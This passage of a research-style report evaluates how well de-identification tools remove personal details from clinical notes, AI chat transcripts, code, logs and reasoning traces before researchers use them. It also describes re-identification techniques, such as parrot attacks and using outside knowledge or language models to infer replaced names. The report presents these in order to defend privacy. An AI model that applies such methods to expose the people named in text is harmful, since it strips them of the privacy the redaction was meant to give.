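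Good surrogates preserve the structure researchers might need. *SHIELD* (2026), a set of real clinical notes with invented identifiers, shifts all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 90, so the gaps between events stay correct. Its fake record numbers have the same length and format as the real ones. Names also need to fit the sentence. According to *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research*, Stanford's software matched surrogate names to the gender of the original names but not their ethnicity.

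The evidence is mixed on whether placeholders or surrogates keep text more useful. Jathanna scored chat queries on how closely they kept their original meaning, and those with surrogates scored 95%, compared with 82% for those with placeholders. But when Maier and colleagues used a program that sorts passages of medical letters into sections, surrogates lowered its accuracy about twice as much as placeholders did.

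Another option is to have a language model fill each gap with something plausible. *Multi-Token Completion for Text Anonymization* (Madaan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) applied this to court judgments, and legal workers preferred its wording to that of three simpler methods. But in one example, the date from which interest ran changed from "23 October 1996" to "30 June". The sentence still reads well, but without a year, nobody could use it to check a calculation.

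Safety researchers face this problem whenever they need to check a model's facts. Suppose a user in Eastmere asks for a local crisis line and the model gives the right number. If the pipeline replaces the town and the number with surrogates, a researcher can't tell whether the original number was correct or made up. With placeholders, the researcher at least knows something is missing. The company could mark the fake details, but that would defeat the main privacy argument for surrogates.

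### Hiding in plain sight

Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2013), in *Hiding in plain sight*, argued that replacing identifiers in clinical notes with realistic surrogates can hide the ones that detectors miss. Suppose a set of transcripts contains 100 names and the detectors miss 2. If the pipeline replaces the other 98 with placeholders, the 2 missed names are the only names left, and any reader can see that they are real. If it replaces the 98 with surrogates, a reader who can't tell the difference and picks one name has a 2% chance of picking a real one.

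In a pilot with 81 notes and three readers, this method hid about 90% of the identifiers that the detector missed. At that rate, a detector with 94% recall would expose 0.6% of identifiers, a tenth of the 6% it missed. The effect was weaker in a later test, where four readers deliberately looked for leaks. *Resilience of clinical text de-identified with "hiding in plain sight"* (Carrell, Malin and colleagues, 2020) reports that they found 27% of the leaks and that 63% of their guesses were wrong. The same detector would then expose about 1.6% of identifiers. That is still much lower than 6%, but there are several ways to find more leaks than those readers did.

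The first is to look for inconsistencies. Suppose the detectors miss Denise Farrow's name in the pharmacist's message but catch it afterwards and replace it with Carol Whitlow. In the transcript, the user accuses Farrow, and the model then discusses Whitlow and recommends reporting her. Both names clearly refer to the same forger, and the one that appears only once is probably real. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving each new mention a 50% chance of getting a new surrogate. In a simulation where detectors missed one identifier in 1,000, 27.1% of documents had an exposed leak with consistent surrogates, compared with 0.1% with this method. I doubt this is worth it for safety research, because a researcher could no longer tell who did what.

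Outside knowledge also helps readers spot leaks. In the 2020 test, readers who worked at the institution found 32% of the leaks, and outsiders found 22%. A colleague from the Eastmere pharmacy would recognise Farrow's name however many fake names surrounded it. A reader may not even need a surviving name. Osborne and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-3, an early language model, tried to identify celebrities from descriptions with surrogate details. It identified none at first, but it identified 69% after the experimenters changed the prompt. Celebrities are unusually easy targets, but the experiment shows that the rest of a description can identify someone whose name has been replaced.

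Attackers can also learn how the company's detectors fail. In a parrot attack, the attacker labels the names in part of the released text, trains a detector on them, and runs it on the rest. Most of these names are surrogates for real names that the company's detectors caught. The attacker's detector therefore tends to miss the same kinds of names as the company's, and a name it doesn't mark may well be a real one that the company missed. Osborne and colleagues say that machine learning could expose about two-thirds of leaks.

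Surrogates can mislead AI attackers, but this protection may not last. Maier and colleagues asked a language model to choose, from ten candidates, the name that had been replaced in a court judgment. It chose correctly 34% of the time when the replacement was a placeholder and 11% when it was a surrogate, which is about the same as guessing. The team suspects that the model remembered the published judgments and that the fake names misled it. But an attacker who knows the method can swap the surrogates for placeholders and get the higher success rate.

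Finally, a real identifier that was missed is hidden only if the text contains enough realistic replacements. The 2013 pilot tested notes with average or high densities of personal details, but many chats mention only one or two people.

### Checking for survivors

The last step is to search the scrubbed text for identifiers that remain. The simplest and most useful check for transcripts is to take every name that any detector found and search the whole transcript for the full name and each part of it. If a detector catches "Denise Farrow" in the reasoning but misses it in the user's message, this search will find the name there. DeidSharp has a similar safeguard, which blocks any output that still contains an identifier the organisation has on record. Burkin didn't test it, because the test notes came without such records.

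The company can also run a second detector over the scrubbed text, though this won't help with names that every detector misses. If the names were replaced with placeholders, any name the second detector finds is either one that was missed earlier or a false alarm. If they were replaced with surrogates, it will mark the fake names too, so the software has to compare its findings with a list of the surrogates it inserted. *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026) points out that a second pass works only if the detector still recognises surrogates as identifiers. If the detector can tell fake names from real ones, the fake names will also be worse at hiding any real names left in the text.

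### What remains in the pharmacist's transcript

The patterns match nothing in the pharmacist's transcript, which has no numbers or email addresses. A good NER model should mark "Denise Farrow" and "Eastmere", and the search for parts of names would catch "Denise" in the reply. With surrogates, the user's message might become: "I'm a pharmacist at the hospital in Calderwick, in my forties, twins at home, and I can't lose this job. Carol Whitlow signed my name to a stock count I never did. Do I report her?"

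The transcript is still useful for studying sycophancy, because the uncertainty in the model's private reasoning and the confidence of its reply are unchanged. A stranger who searches for hospital pharmacists in Calderwick will be searching the wrong place. But the transcript still includes the job, the age band, the twins and the disputed stock count, which could help identify the pharmacist.

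## How much de-identification systems miss in clinical notes

To find out what the pipeline used on the pharmacist's transcript would miss in a million others, someone has to mark every identifier in a sample by hand and compare those marks with the software's. Most evidence of this kind comes from medicine. Hospitals wanted to share notes for research long before chatbots existed, US law specified what they had to remove, and researchers have spent two decades building collections of hand-marked notes to test their tools on.

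### The benchmarks

The best-known collections come from i2b2, a US medical informatics project that ran public competitions in de-identification. It released 889 hospital discharge summaries in 2006 and 1,304 records from 296 patients in 2014. Each set came with a gold standard, human annotations that serve as the answer key. A 2016 competition used psychiatric records, and many established tools did worse on them.

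The best system in 2014 reached an F1 score of 0.977. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system with 97.7% precision and 97.7% recall would get this score. However, *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes* (Moore, Ranisau and colleagues, 2023) reports a rerun of six open detectors on six sets of notes, in which all six did worse than their developers had reported, even on the same benchmark.

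Part of the gap comes from disagreement about what counts as an identifier. Some annotators mark professions, lone years and ages under 90, and others don't. Philter's developers removed items that Safe Harbor doesn't require from the i2b2 answer key before scoring their rule-based tool against it. That is reasonable, but it means two recall figures for the same tool on the same notes can be based on different sets of identifiers.

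The names in these public collections are also invented, because publishing the real ones would be illegal. Invented names can be easier to find than real ones if they all come from a tidy list. They can also be much harder to find, and the 2006 set included names like "Bell Nexbeathefarst" to make them difficult for software to detect. Recent studies mostly use other notes for these reasons, and because the i2b2 notes are old and cover few kinds of document.

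### What recent systems find

Palacios and colleagues tested de-identification systems on 100 notes from the cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital, in which three annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. They gave eight general language models a prompt listing the 18 Safe Harbor categories. For comparison, they ran two specialised systems, the token classifier OpenMed and Stanford's TiDE, which combines rules with a name recogniser.

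Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best balance of recall (96.0%) and precision (88.3%). DeepSeek V3.2 had higher recall (98.3%) but produced more than three times as many false positives. Recall was 80.1% for OpenMed and 75.9% for TiDE.

The comparison puts TiDE at a slight disadvantage, because it normally receives a list of each patient's known names and numbers, which the team withheld so that every system had the same text. Even without the list, TiDE had the highest recall (97.6%) on a second set of 49 notes from the same hospital, where most identifiers were of the standard kinds. The language models' advantage therefore comes mainly from identifiers with no standard format. In the cancer notes, TiDE found every medical record number but only 48% of phone numbers, a category that included pager codes and internal extensions. The four best language models scored about 49 percentage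 points higher on phone numbers. In the catch-all category of other unique identifiers, even the best models found only 50% to 78%.

Dates made up 72% of the identifiers in these notes, so overall recall mostly measures how well a system finds dates. Dates are easy to find, so high overall recall can hide poor recall on other types of identifiers. On *SHIELD*, the set of 1,381 Stanford notes with invented identifiers, four language models each found at least 96% of the dates, but none found more than 66% of the locations.

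In the location figure, a location counted as found only if the model marked at least 80% of its characters. When measured by token instead, recall on locations reached 90%. Either the models caught most of each address but missed part of it, or they caught the long addresses and missed short mentions, such as a town name by itself. "Eastmere" in the pharmacist's message is a short mention.

Burkin compared the DeidSharp toolkit with five open tools on nursing notes and discharge summaries from one Boston hospital. The recall-first version of DeidSharp replaces any text that its patterns, clinical name recogniser or language model marks. The precision-first version leaves out the name recogniser.

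| Detector | Nursing notes: recall | Nursing notes: precision | Discharge summaries: recall | Discharge summaries: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeidSharp, recall first | 98.9% | 54.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| DeidSharp, precision first | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| deid (rules and lists) | 97.3% | 72.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| Stanford/Penn (trained clinical model) | 96.1% | 63.6% | 73.8% | 98.3% |
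| Philter (rules and lists) | 91.5% | 6.7% | 99.4% | 72.5% |
| GLiNER (general name recogniser) | 76.8% | 11.1% | 61.7% | 56.7% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 32.9% | 59.2% | 28.8% | 96.4% |

No system did best on every set of notes. Philter found the most identifying details in the discharge summaries but came fifth on the nursing notes. There, the recall-first version's lead over deid was too small to rule out chance, though deid had an advantage because its developers built it on those notes.

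Precision is lower on the nursing notes for every tool, largely because the 1,307 notes contain only 889 identifiers. With so few to find, even a modest number of false alarms can outnumber the true identifiers. Even with a precision of 6.7%, Philter removed only about 8% of the ordinary text, though that is far more than the 0.6% that the recall-first version removed.

Stanford/Penn's poor result on the discharge summaries is probably due more to the test than to the model. The public version of these summaries has blanks where the identifiers were, and Burkin filled the blanks with invented details. Where the context didn't show what kind of detail was missing, Burkin put in a first name or surname, and these names made up 44% of all the identifiers. Stanford/Penn found 41% of these names and more than 99% of the other identifiers.

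The studies also use different definitions of a found identifier, so their detection rates aren't directly comparable. Burkin counts an identifier as found if a detector marks any part of it. By that rule, Philter found 99.4% of the identifiers in the summaries, but it covered only 83% of those identifiers' characters, so parts of many stayed readable. Palacios and colleagues are stricter and count an identifier as missed if its text still appears anywhere in the output.

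Privacy Filter did worst on both sets, but Burkin didn't adjust it for higher recall, and it has no label for hospitals. It did better (70%) on invented search queries like those a clinician might type. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues, 2026) reports 72% on Dutch hospital notes, with help from software that completed partial detections and added patient and staff names from the hospital's records. On general-practice notes, Privacy Filter removed 11.5% of the non-identifying text, compared with 0.3% for a model the team had trained on hospital notes. These results are a good reason not to rely on Privacy Filter alone for text about people's health.

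Extra rounds of checking helped surprisingly little. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 arrangements of several models, or several passes of one model, on the same note. None beat a single pass with a good prompt on F1. A vote among three models reached the highest recall, 98.6% against 98.1%, but with lower precision and at about six times the cost. The team's explanation is that the first pass already has the whole note as input, so a second pass adds no new information and may reverse correct decisions. Burkin's self-check was an extreme case of such reversals, with the model discarding a quarter of the true identifiers it had just found.

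### Local names and mistakes in the answer key

Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 identifiers in its main run on the 100 cancer notes. Of these, 61 were names that mean something only at that hospital: 38 abbreviations for institutions, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, 15 names of buildings or facilities, and 8 department or clinic codes. A model working only from the Safe Harbor categories can easily misclassify "TCH" as a medical abbreviation.

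The team then added four categories to the prompt, with examples: staff names next to their credentials, pager numbers, institution names and abbreviations, and building names. With this prompt, Sonnet caught 48 of the 61. Average recall on all identifiers rose from 95.8% to 97.5%, but precision fell from 88% to 81% because the model also began removing text such as clock times, laboratory values and drug doses. Further instructions, with examples of text to leave alone, raised precision to 83% but lowered recall by about half a point.

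This fix takes little effort, but it probably worked better here than it would elsewhere, because the team wrote the new instructions after studying the model's errors on these same 100 notes. Another hospital would have to find its own abbreviations first. An AI company would have a harder job, since its users work at thousands of organisations with their own abbreviations and building names.

The models also removed 414 items that the annotators hadn't marked. These counted as false alarms, but many were hospital abbreviations, building names and operating-room codes. An expert checked 49 of them in context and judged all 49 to be true identifiers. The team then corrected the answer key for the ten notes where the models and the annotators disagreed most, which raised the number of identifiers marked in those notes from 1,531 to 1,758.

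With the original prompt, Sonnet's recall on those ten notes was 97.2% by the old key and 84.7% by the new one. The score fell only because the new key included identifiers that the annotators and Sonnet, with that prompt, had both missed. The team chose these ten notes because they were the worst, so the 12.5-point drop can't be assumed to apply to every published score. The new key also favours the models somewhat, because it added only terms that models had flagged and so still omits any identifier that both the annotators and the models missed.

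Other benchmarks have the same weakness. SHIELD's annotators began with a language model's suggestions, which may have made them less likely to notice identifiers that language models miss. The answer key for Burkin's discharge summaries consists of the blanks left by the hospital's own de-identification, so it omits any identifier that process missed. Published recall covers only the identifiers in the answer key, and true recall is probably lower. True precision is probably higher than published, because some "false alarms" are real identifiers.

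### Moving a detector to a new site

Almost every detector does best on notes like those its developers used. Moore, Ranisau and colleagues tested a model trained on the 2014 i2b2 records. It found 72% of the names in the i2b2 test notes, 39% in the Boston nursing notes and 14% in radiology reports from a children's hospital in Toronto. They suspect the model had learned where names tend to appear. In the i2b2 records, most names are at the top of the document near the record number, while nurses and radiologists put them anywhere.

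Two rule-based tools found 97% of the names in the nursing notes, but both came from work on notes from the same hospital. One of them, deid, found only half the names in the Toronto reports. The 97% result is therefore weak evidence that rule-based tools handle unfamiliar notes better than trained models do.

When a model is used on a new set of records, its recall falls more for some types of identifier than for others. The SHIELD team trained a small model on Stanford notes and tested it on the i2b2 records. Recall fell from 90% to 85% on doctors' names, from 94% to 85% on dates, and from 79% to 39% on hospital names. Part of the drop on hospital names comes from disagreement about where a name begins and ends, because recall fell only from 88% to 73% when the team counted tokens instead of whole names. A model may also never have seen the names of another region's hospitals, while dates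 look much the same everywhere.

Hellemans and colleagues found a similar loss within one country. They trained a model on 4,470 notes from Antwerp University Hospital. It detected 98.9% of the identifying characters in other notes from that hospital, about as many as the two doctors who annotated those notes, but only 87.0% in notes from a Belgian general practice. Qwen3-8B, a small general language model, dropped from 84.2% to 60.8%.

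The team also trained a model entirely on invented notes. It did slightly worse than the hospital-trained model in the hospital (96.1%) and better in the general practice (90.3%). A model trained on real notes from one hospital seems to learn that hospital's habits along with the task. When the team changed how patients' names were formatted in a set of invented notes, the hospital-trained model lost 19 points of recall. The model trained on invented notes lost no more than 5 points from any change of names, dates or formats. A single annotator marked the general practice notes, so some of the difference between the two settings may come from the marking.

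Language may matter too. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on Dutch notes. The model found 569 of 879 identifiers (65%) and wrongly marked 4,848 other pieces of text. The prompt was short and had no worked examples, so this isn't a clean comparison with the Texas results, but it shows how badly a capable general model can do with a careless setup.

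Even at one site, recall can differ between groups of people. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained models on discharge summaries that they had filled with invented US-style names, addresses and phone numbers. BERT, a widely used type of model, found 99% of the identifiers in similar notes. Its recall fell to between 75% and 83% when the team instead used identifiers typical of Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French or Bengali speakers. The models performed about equally well on men's and women's names.

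This problem was easy to fix by training on a mixture of naming traditions. BERT then found more than 99% of the identifiers from each tradition, and at least 98% from those five traditions even when the team left the tested one out of the training. Zambare and colleagues also report that BERT lost only about a point of recall when they trained it on discharge summaries and tested it on referral letters, or the reverse. But they had filled both sets with details from the same generator, so the test changed only the style of writing, while a real move to another hospital also changes the style of the names.

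### From recall to leaked identifiers

A system with high recall can still miss identifiers in most documents. Sonnet, with 96% recall, missed 211 identifiers in 100 notes, or about two per note. The number of misses per document depends heavily on how many identifiers each document contains, as Burkin's results show. The recall-first version of DeidSharp missed 10 identifiers in 1,307 nursing notes, or about one for every 130 notes. In 494 discharge summaries, it missed 1,371, or almost three per summary. Its recall was less than 4 percentage points lower on the summaries, but each summary had about 59 identifiers, while most nursing notes had one or none.

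A simple formula gives a rough idea of how many documents will come out clean. Suppose a detector finds each identifier with probability r, and its errors are independent, meaning that missing one identifier makes it no more likely to miss another. The chance that it finds all n identifiers in a document is then

P(clean) = rⁿ

If misses are independent, a detector with 98% recall would catch every identifier in about 90% of notes that contain five (0.98⁵). The Texas notes averaged 53 identifiers. The detector would catch every identifier in only about 34% of notes with that many (0.98⁵³), so about two-thirds would leak at least one. To get 90% of them clean, a detector would need a recall of about 99.8%.

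Real errors aren't independent. DeepSeek V3.2 had 98.3% recall on the Texas notes. At that recall, the formula predicts that 40% of the notes would be clean, but about 60% were. No model in the study got above 65%.

The formula is too pessimistic here for two reasons. First, the notes varied greatly in length, and short notes with few identifiers are much more likely to be clean than the average of 53 implies. Second, the errors were clustered. A detector that doesn't recognise "TCH" will tend to miss it every time it appears, and notes full of local names accounted for much of the worst recall. DeepSeek's roughly 90 misses fell in about 40 of the 100 notes, an average of a little over two per affected note.

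Because missed identifiers clump together, fewer people are exposed than the formula suggests, but more identifiers are left in for each of them. Different models also miss some of the same identifiers. In the Texas study, a fifth of the misses by the four best language models were common to all four, and most of these were ambiguous partial dates and local names.

The best result from actual use comes from the University of California, San Francisco. Hellemans and colleagues report that the university has used Philter to de-identify more than 130 million notes from 2.75 million patients, and that over 600 researchers can now use the notes. Outside auditors found no remaining Safe Harbor identifiers except dates. They estimated that shifted dates left fewer than 0.025% of patients at risk of re-identification, which would be fewer than 700 people.

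That result is much better than the benchmarks suggest, but it isn't a fair guide to how Philter would perform elsewhere, because its developers built it at the same university. On Boston's nursing notes, it missed 76 of the 889 identifiers. Auditors also can't read all 130 million notes, so some could still contain identifiers even if the auditors find none in the notes they read.

### Missed dates and missed surnames

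Recall gives every identifier the same weight, although some are far more dangerous to miss. An unusual surname left in a note may let a reader find the person with one web search and link the rest of the note to them. A date such as "seen on 12 March" is less revealing, because the reader would also need other information, such as an appointment list or a news report of an accident that day.

Shifted dates can still reveal the real ones. If a pipeline shifts all of a patient's dates by the same number of days but misses one of two mentions of the admission date, the gap between the real date and the shifted one reveals the number of days, and with it the patient's other real dates. Weekdays can also reveal the shift. At Antwerp University Hospital, 91% of the notes dated from Monday to Friday, so anyone with enough of a patient's notes could rule out shifts that put too many of them on weekends.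 Hellemans and colleagues therefore treat shifted dates as pseudonymised, not anonymous.

Detectors tend to be worse at finding names than dates. Names were 22% of the identifiers in the Texas notes, or about 1,190. With the original prompt, Sonnet found about 93% of them. The roughly 85 names it missed made up about 40% of all the identifiers it missed. Some of these names belonged to doctors and nurses instead of patients. The notes also contained more than 3,800 dates, so a detector that found every date but missed half the names would still have had an overall recall of about 89%.

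## How well the methods work on chats, code and model reasoning

A detector that works well on clinical notes may do much worse on AI transcripts. A single transcript can move from a question about a divorce to a pasted contract to an error message from a program. Several differences are likely to cause trouble:

- Transcripts have no fixed layout, so a detector can't rely on names appearing near the top of the page.
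- Users write in many languages, often without capital letters or punctuation.
- They paste in contracts, CVs and emails that concern other people.
- They spread details over many turns, with the town in one message and the job in another.
- Code and logs contain passwords, access keys and user names, often with no sentence around them to show what they are.
- The model repeats what the user told it, so the software may have to find the same detail several times.

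Tests published in 2026 cover most of these differences, but usually one at a time and mostly in invented text.

### Documents, code and logs

*REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 documents, including medical forms, emails, source code, server logs and terminal sessions (records of typed commands and their output). About half the documents came from real sources, such as public forms. The team generated the rest, including all the emails, code, logs and terminal sessions.

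The answer key has two kinds of marked item. Mandatory items, such as access keys, must always go. Contextual items may or may not need to go, depending on who will read the text. The team's measure, the R-Score, works roughly like this:

R-Score = mandatory items covered / (all mandatory items + penalties for partly covered contextual items + penalties for removing ordinary text)

Suppose a log contains 10 mandatory items. A detector covers eight completely, half of the ninth and none of the tenth, which earns 8.5 points. It also incurs penalties of 0.4 for covering only 60% of a contextual item, 1 for removing one harmless word, and 2 for removing all the ordinary text between two items.

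R-Score = 8.5 / (10 + 0.4 + 1 + 2) = 8.5 / 13.4 ≈ 0.63

This detector covered 85% of what it had to cover, so an R-Score of 0.63 doesn't mean that 37% of the identifiers leaked.

| Detector | Medical | Emails | Code | Logs | Terminal sessions | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
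| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| GLiNER (best version) | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

All four detectors did worse on logs and terminal sessions than on medical documents. Privacy Filter slightly beat Opus 4.6 on code but did worst of the four on logs. Newer general models have replaced Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and may score higher. The team got better results from general models by having them edit the document as a file than by asking for the identifiers in an ordinary prompt.

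People disagree about what to remove, too. Brynjólfsson and colleagues asked 85 US adults to redact parts of the ordinary documents. The study left out code and logs because those need specialist knowledge. The participants removed 89% of the mandatory items and left 94% of the ordinary text alone, but they removed only 48% of the contextual items. Some removed nearly all of the contextual items and others hardly any. Pairs of participants who saw the same item disagreed about whether to remove it 33% of the time for contextual items and 18% of the time for mandatory ones. A company that hires reviewers without giving them a written policy should therefore expect inconsistent results.

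The R-Score avoids this disagreement by not penalising detectors for leaving in contextual items, which makes it a poor guide to whether someone could identify the pharmacist. A detector could get a perfect score while leaving in the job, the age band and the twins, because all three would probably count as contextual. The benchmark also assumes that a reader can't look anything up elsewhere, whereas the ICO's motivated intruder can search the internet.

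### Other languages and partial identifiers

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 invented texts, including chat transcripts and log entries, with 40 texts in each of 25 languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest F1 (0.636), followed by GPT-4.1 (0.597), Privacy Filter (0.512), GLiNER (0.320) and Presidio (0.195), a free Microsoft toolkit that combines patterns with a name recogniser. The two general language models, Claude and GPT-4.1, led in all 25 languages.

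Sonnet's score is much lower than its 96% recall on the Texas cancer notes, but this test is much stricter. A detector must label each identifier with the correct one of 51 types. If it labels a passport number as a driving licence, it gets no credit, although a pipeline would remove the number either way. Each full name also counts as three items: the full name, the first name and the surname. The answer key also includes details already masked, such as "[NAME]". The scores therefore probably understate how much identifying text the detectors would remove.

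Presidio found 23% of the identifiers written out in full but only 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. Sonnet found 84% of the partial ones. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive details, which included religion, health and date of birth, and Sonnet found 77%. Vats and colleagues warn that invented text may state a religion or an illness more plainly than real text does.

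OpenAI's own tests suggest Privacy Filter is weaker outside English. The tests used invented sentences with a clue just before each identifier. The model found 96% of identifiers in English and between 72% and 82% in each of eleven other languages. If a company used the same settings for every language, the published transcripts would probably expose people who write in other languages more often than people who write in English.

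### Why Privacy Filter scores 0.96 on one test and 0.58 on another

Privacy Filter did far better on PII-Masking-300k, a large set of invented texts in six languages, with an F1 of 0.96 (98% recall and 94% precision). This test differs in several ways from the one that gave it an R-Score of 0.58.

OpenAI's test counted tokens, so a long address counted more than a short name, and a detector that caught most of the address got most of the credit. F1 fell to 0.93 when a detection had to match the whole identifier exactly. The R-Score instead weights each mandatory item equally and separately penalizes each piece of ordinary text removed.

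The test also covered only the kinds of detail that Privacy Filter is designed to find, because OpenAI matched the dataset's labels to the model's eight categories and dropped any label without a match.

OpenAI also corrected the answer key, but this explains little of the gap. GPT-5.4 reviewed the detections that weren't in the key and judged about 10,000 of them to be real identifiers. Human reviewers checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all 100. Excluding these cases from scoring raised F1 only from 0.96 to 0.97.

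The texts themselves probably matter most. The median RedactionBench document contains 108 marked items, while the median sample in a related dataset from the publisher of PII-Masking-300k contains three. OpenAI also treats PII-Masking-300k as similar to Privacy Filter's training data, although it didn't train the model on that dataset.

On the slightly less familiar text of SPY, an invented set of medical consultations and legal questions, Privacy Filter had a recall of 80% and a precision of 41%, for an F1 of 0.55. The precision figure is partly misleading because SPY marks only details about the person asking the question, so detecting anyone else's name counts as a false alarm.

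Extra training fixed most of this. F1 rose to 0.88 after OpenAI trained the model on 1% of SPY's training texts, and to 0.96 with 10%. An AI company could probably gain a lot by marking identifiers in a sample of its own transcripts and training a detector on that sample. It would have to mark third parties' identifiers too, because a detector trained under SPY's rule would learn to leave Denise Farrow's name in.

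### Numbers and names in tutoring chats

Real conversations between students and tutors are closer to chatbot transcripts than most of these invented texts are. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 online maths sessions from a US company that had already removed identifiers with Presidio and its own rules. The researchers never saw the original text. They had a language model judge from context whether each removal was correct, and refined the model's instructions after checking its decisions on 100 sessions by hand.

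The company's software removed something from 4,648 messages, and in 65% of these it removed something harmless. In one message, it replaced part of the answer to 9351 ÷ 7 with a label for a US driver's licence. More than half of the wrong removals were in passages dense with maths, which made up only 37% of the text.

Safety researchers would have the same problem with chatbot transcripts. To find out whether a model states wrong answers confidently, they need to see the answers. Code and scientific questions also contain many numbers that can look like dates, phone numbers or account numbers.

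The software had also missed 159 names, sometimes because of trivial differences in typing that are common in chatbot messages. In the researchers' made-up examples, Presidio finds the name in "hey Olivia" but misses it in "hey olivia". It finds "Alex" in "Hi Alex," but misses the name without the comma.

The team then filled the gaps with invented names and other plausible text, and compared detectors on the result. Presidio found 75% of the identifiers, with 25% precision. Gemini 3 Pro found 76%, with 89% precision, when the prompt specified which messages were mostly maths. Gemini 3 Pro wrongly marked 16 pieces of text as dates, compared with 3,386 for Presidio.

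Most of this improvement came from using a general language model. Gemini's F1 was 0.818 with a basic prompt and 0.821 with the information about maths, a difference well within the margin of error. Gemini still missed about a quarter of the identifiers. Even with the maths information, it found 82% in ordinary conversation but only 62% in the maths passages.

Detectors can also remove names that identify nobody in the conversation. Presidio often masked fictional people in maths problems, such as an Alex who has five apples. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter sometimes masks public organisations and places. If a detector masks politicians' names, researchers can't use the transcripts to study political bias. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work on course discussion forums in which language models found many more identifiers but also often removed too much.

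### Passwords, access keys and file paths

OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on CredData, a collection of source code containing real credentials (passwords and access keys) and harmless strings that resemble them. The model found 96.5% of the credential text, and 75% of the text it flagged was credentials.

Its F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.62 when only exact matches counted. This is less worrying for access keys than it would be for names, because a long key is usually useless to a thief once most of its characters are hidden, while "Farrow" alone might identify Denise.

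The 96.5% recall may not carry over to agent logs, where credentials often appear without a clue such as a variable called "api_key". In OpenAI's invented test sentences, Privacy Filter found 71% of credentials that came straight after a clue but only 36% of those without one.

Unusual formatting causes more misses. Privacy Filter found 63% of identifiers when OpenAI added odd spaces and 67% when OpenAI wrote digits as words. Line breaks can also cause errors. In one example, OpenAI split a LinkedIn address over several lines, and the model marked two pieces of it as people's names.

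User names in file paths are easier to find. Many computers keep a user's files in a folder named after the user, such as "/home/dfarrow/". Software can use a pattern to find the name there, then search the rest of the log for "dfarrow".

None of these tests uses real agent logs with identifiers marked by hand, so none directly estimates how much a detector would miss in such logs. Brynjólfsson and colleagues generated their logs because every public collection they found contained only harmless text. Publishing real logs with the identifiers marked would expose the people in them, unless someone first replaced the identifiers with surrogates, as hospitals have done for clinical benchmarks. A company that already holds real logs can mark a sample privately and publish only the detector's scores.

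### Reasoning traces

In *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026), Ahrend, Eder and colleagues gave six models prompts containing an invented detail, such as a phone number, and then asked for it. The detail appeared in 52% of the outputs when they asked directly and 86% when they told the model to reason step by step. These rates don't apply to ordinary chats, because the prompts asked for the detail. In a separate experiment, most of the models leaked much more once they were allowed any reasoning, and raising the limit made little further difference. Keeping traces short may therefore do little to protect users.

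Ahrend and colleagues also tested whether detectors could recognise outputs that contained the detail. This is easier than redaction, which requires the detector to mark the exact text. Claude Opus, acting as a judge, had the highest average recall at 85%. GLiNER2, a newer version of GLiNER, reached 56%, and a set of patterns reached 41%.

The results behind these averages varied widely depending on which model wrote the outputs. The team also calculated an F1 score that gives the most weight to credit card and social security numbers. On this measure, the Opus judge scored over 0.99 on outputs from Llama 3.3 but 0.26 on those from DeepSeek-R1. No detector scored above 0.64 on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. A company that has tested its detector on one model's reasoning should therefore test it again before sharing another model's traces.

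The team suspects that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning puts details in contexts that detectors don't recognise. The experiment can't show how often a model rewords a detail, because the team counted only exact repeats, allowing for minor differences in format.

Rewording would also weaken the final search for repeats of details that a detector caught elsewhere in the transcript. The pharmacist wrote that Farrow "signed my name", and the model reworded this as "forged a signature", which a search for the pharmacist's words would miss.

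The traces in this study came from short test prompts about invented details. Real traces can be much longer and mention several people, so a company would need to mark the personal details in some of its own traces to find out how well its detectors work.

### Private details in chats that are already public

WildChat is a public collection of one million ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share them. According to Mollaeefar and colleagues, its creators used name recognisers to redact the conversations before release, but a later study by Mireshghallah and colleagues still found many private disclosures. WildChat isn't a typical sample of chatbot use, because its anonymous access attracted an unusual group of users and a disproportionate number of toxic conversations.

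The chats that users shared through public links had no such scrubbing before they appeared online. Mollaeefar and colleagues' model detected private details in 8% of them overall, but the rate ranged from 7% for ChatGPT and 10% for Gemini to 37% for Copilot. Long conversations were 2.5 times as likely as short ones to contain private details. A company therefore can't safely assume that another company's rate applies to its own chats, or estimate its own rate from short chats.

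The team rated 76% of the disclosures as low risk, but 247 of the 9,623 as critical. The critical category covered passwords and access keys, financial account details, health records of identifiable people, and information about children. After a public backlash, the chatbot companies removed old links or changed how sharing worked, and began having the chats removed from search results. Public web archives had already preserved some of the chats. The researchers chose to delete their own copy after the study instead of publishing it.

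Scrubbing can also fail when the software removes the right words, because a reader can sometimes work out what they were. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) measured this with 514 human-written texts, mostly emails from Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state. They listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from the texts and wrote 187 policies about what to keep secret, such as instructors' names or a company's strategy. After a model redacted each text, GPT-4.1-mini judged which facts a reader could still infer.

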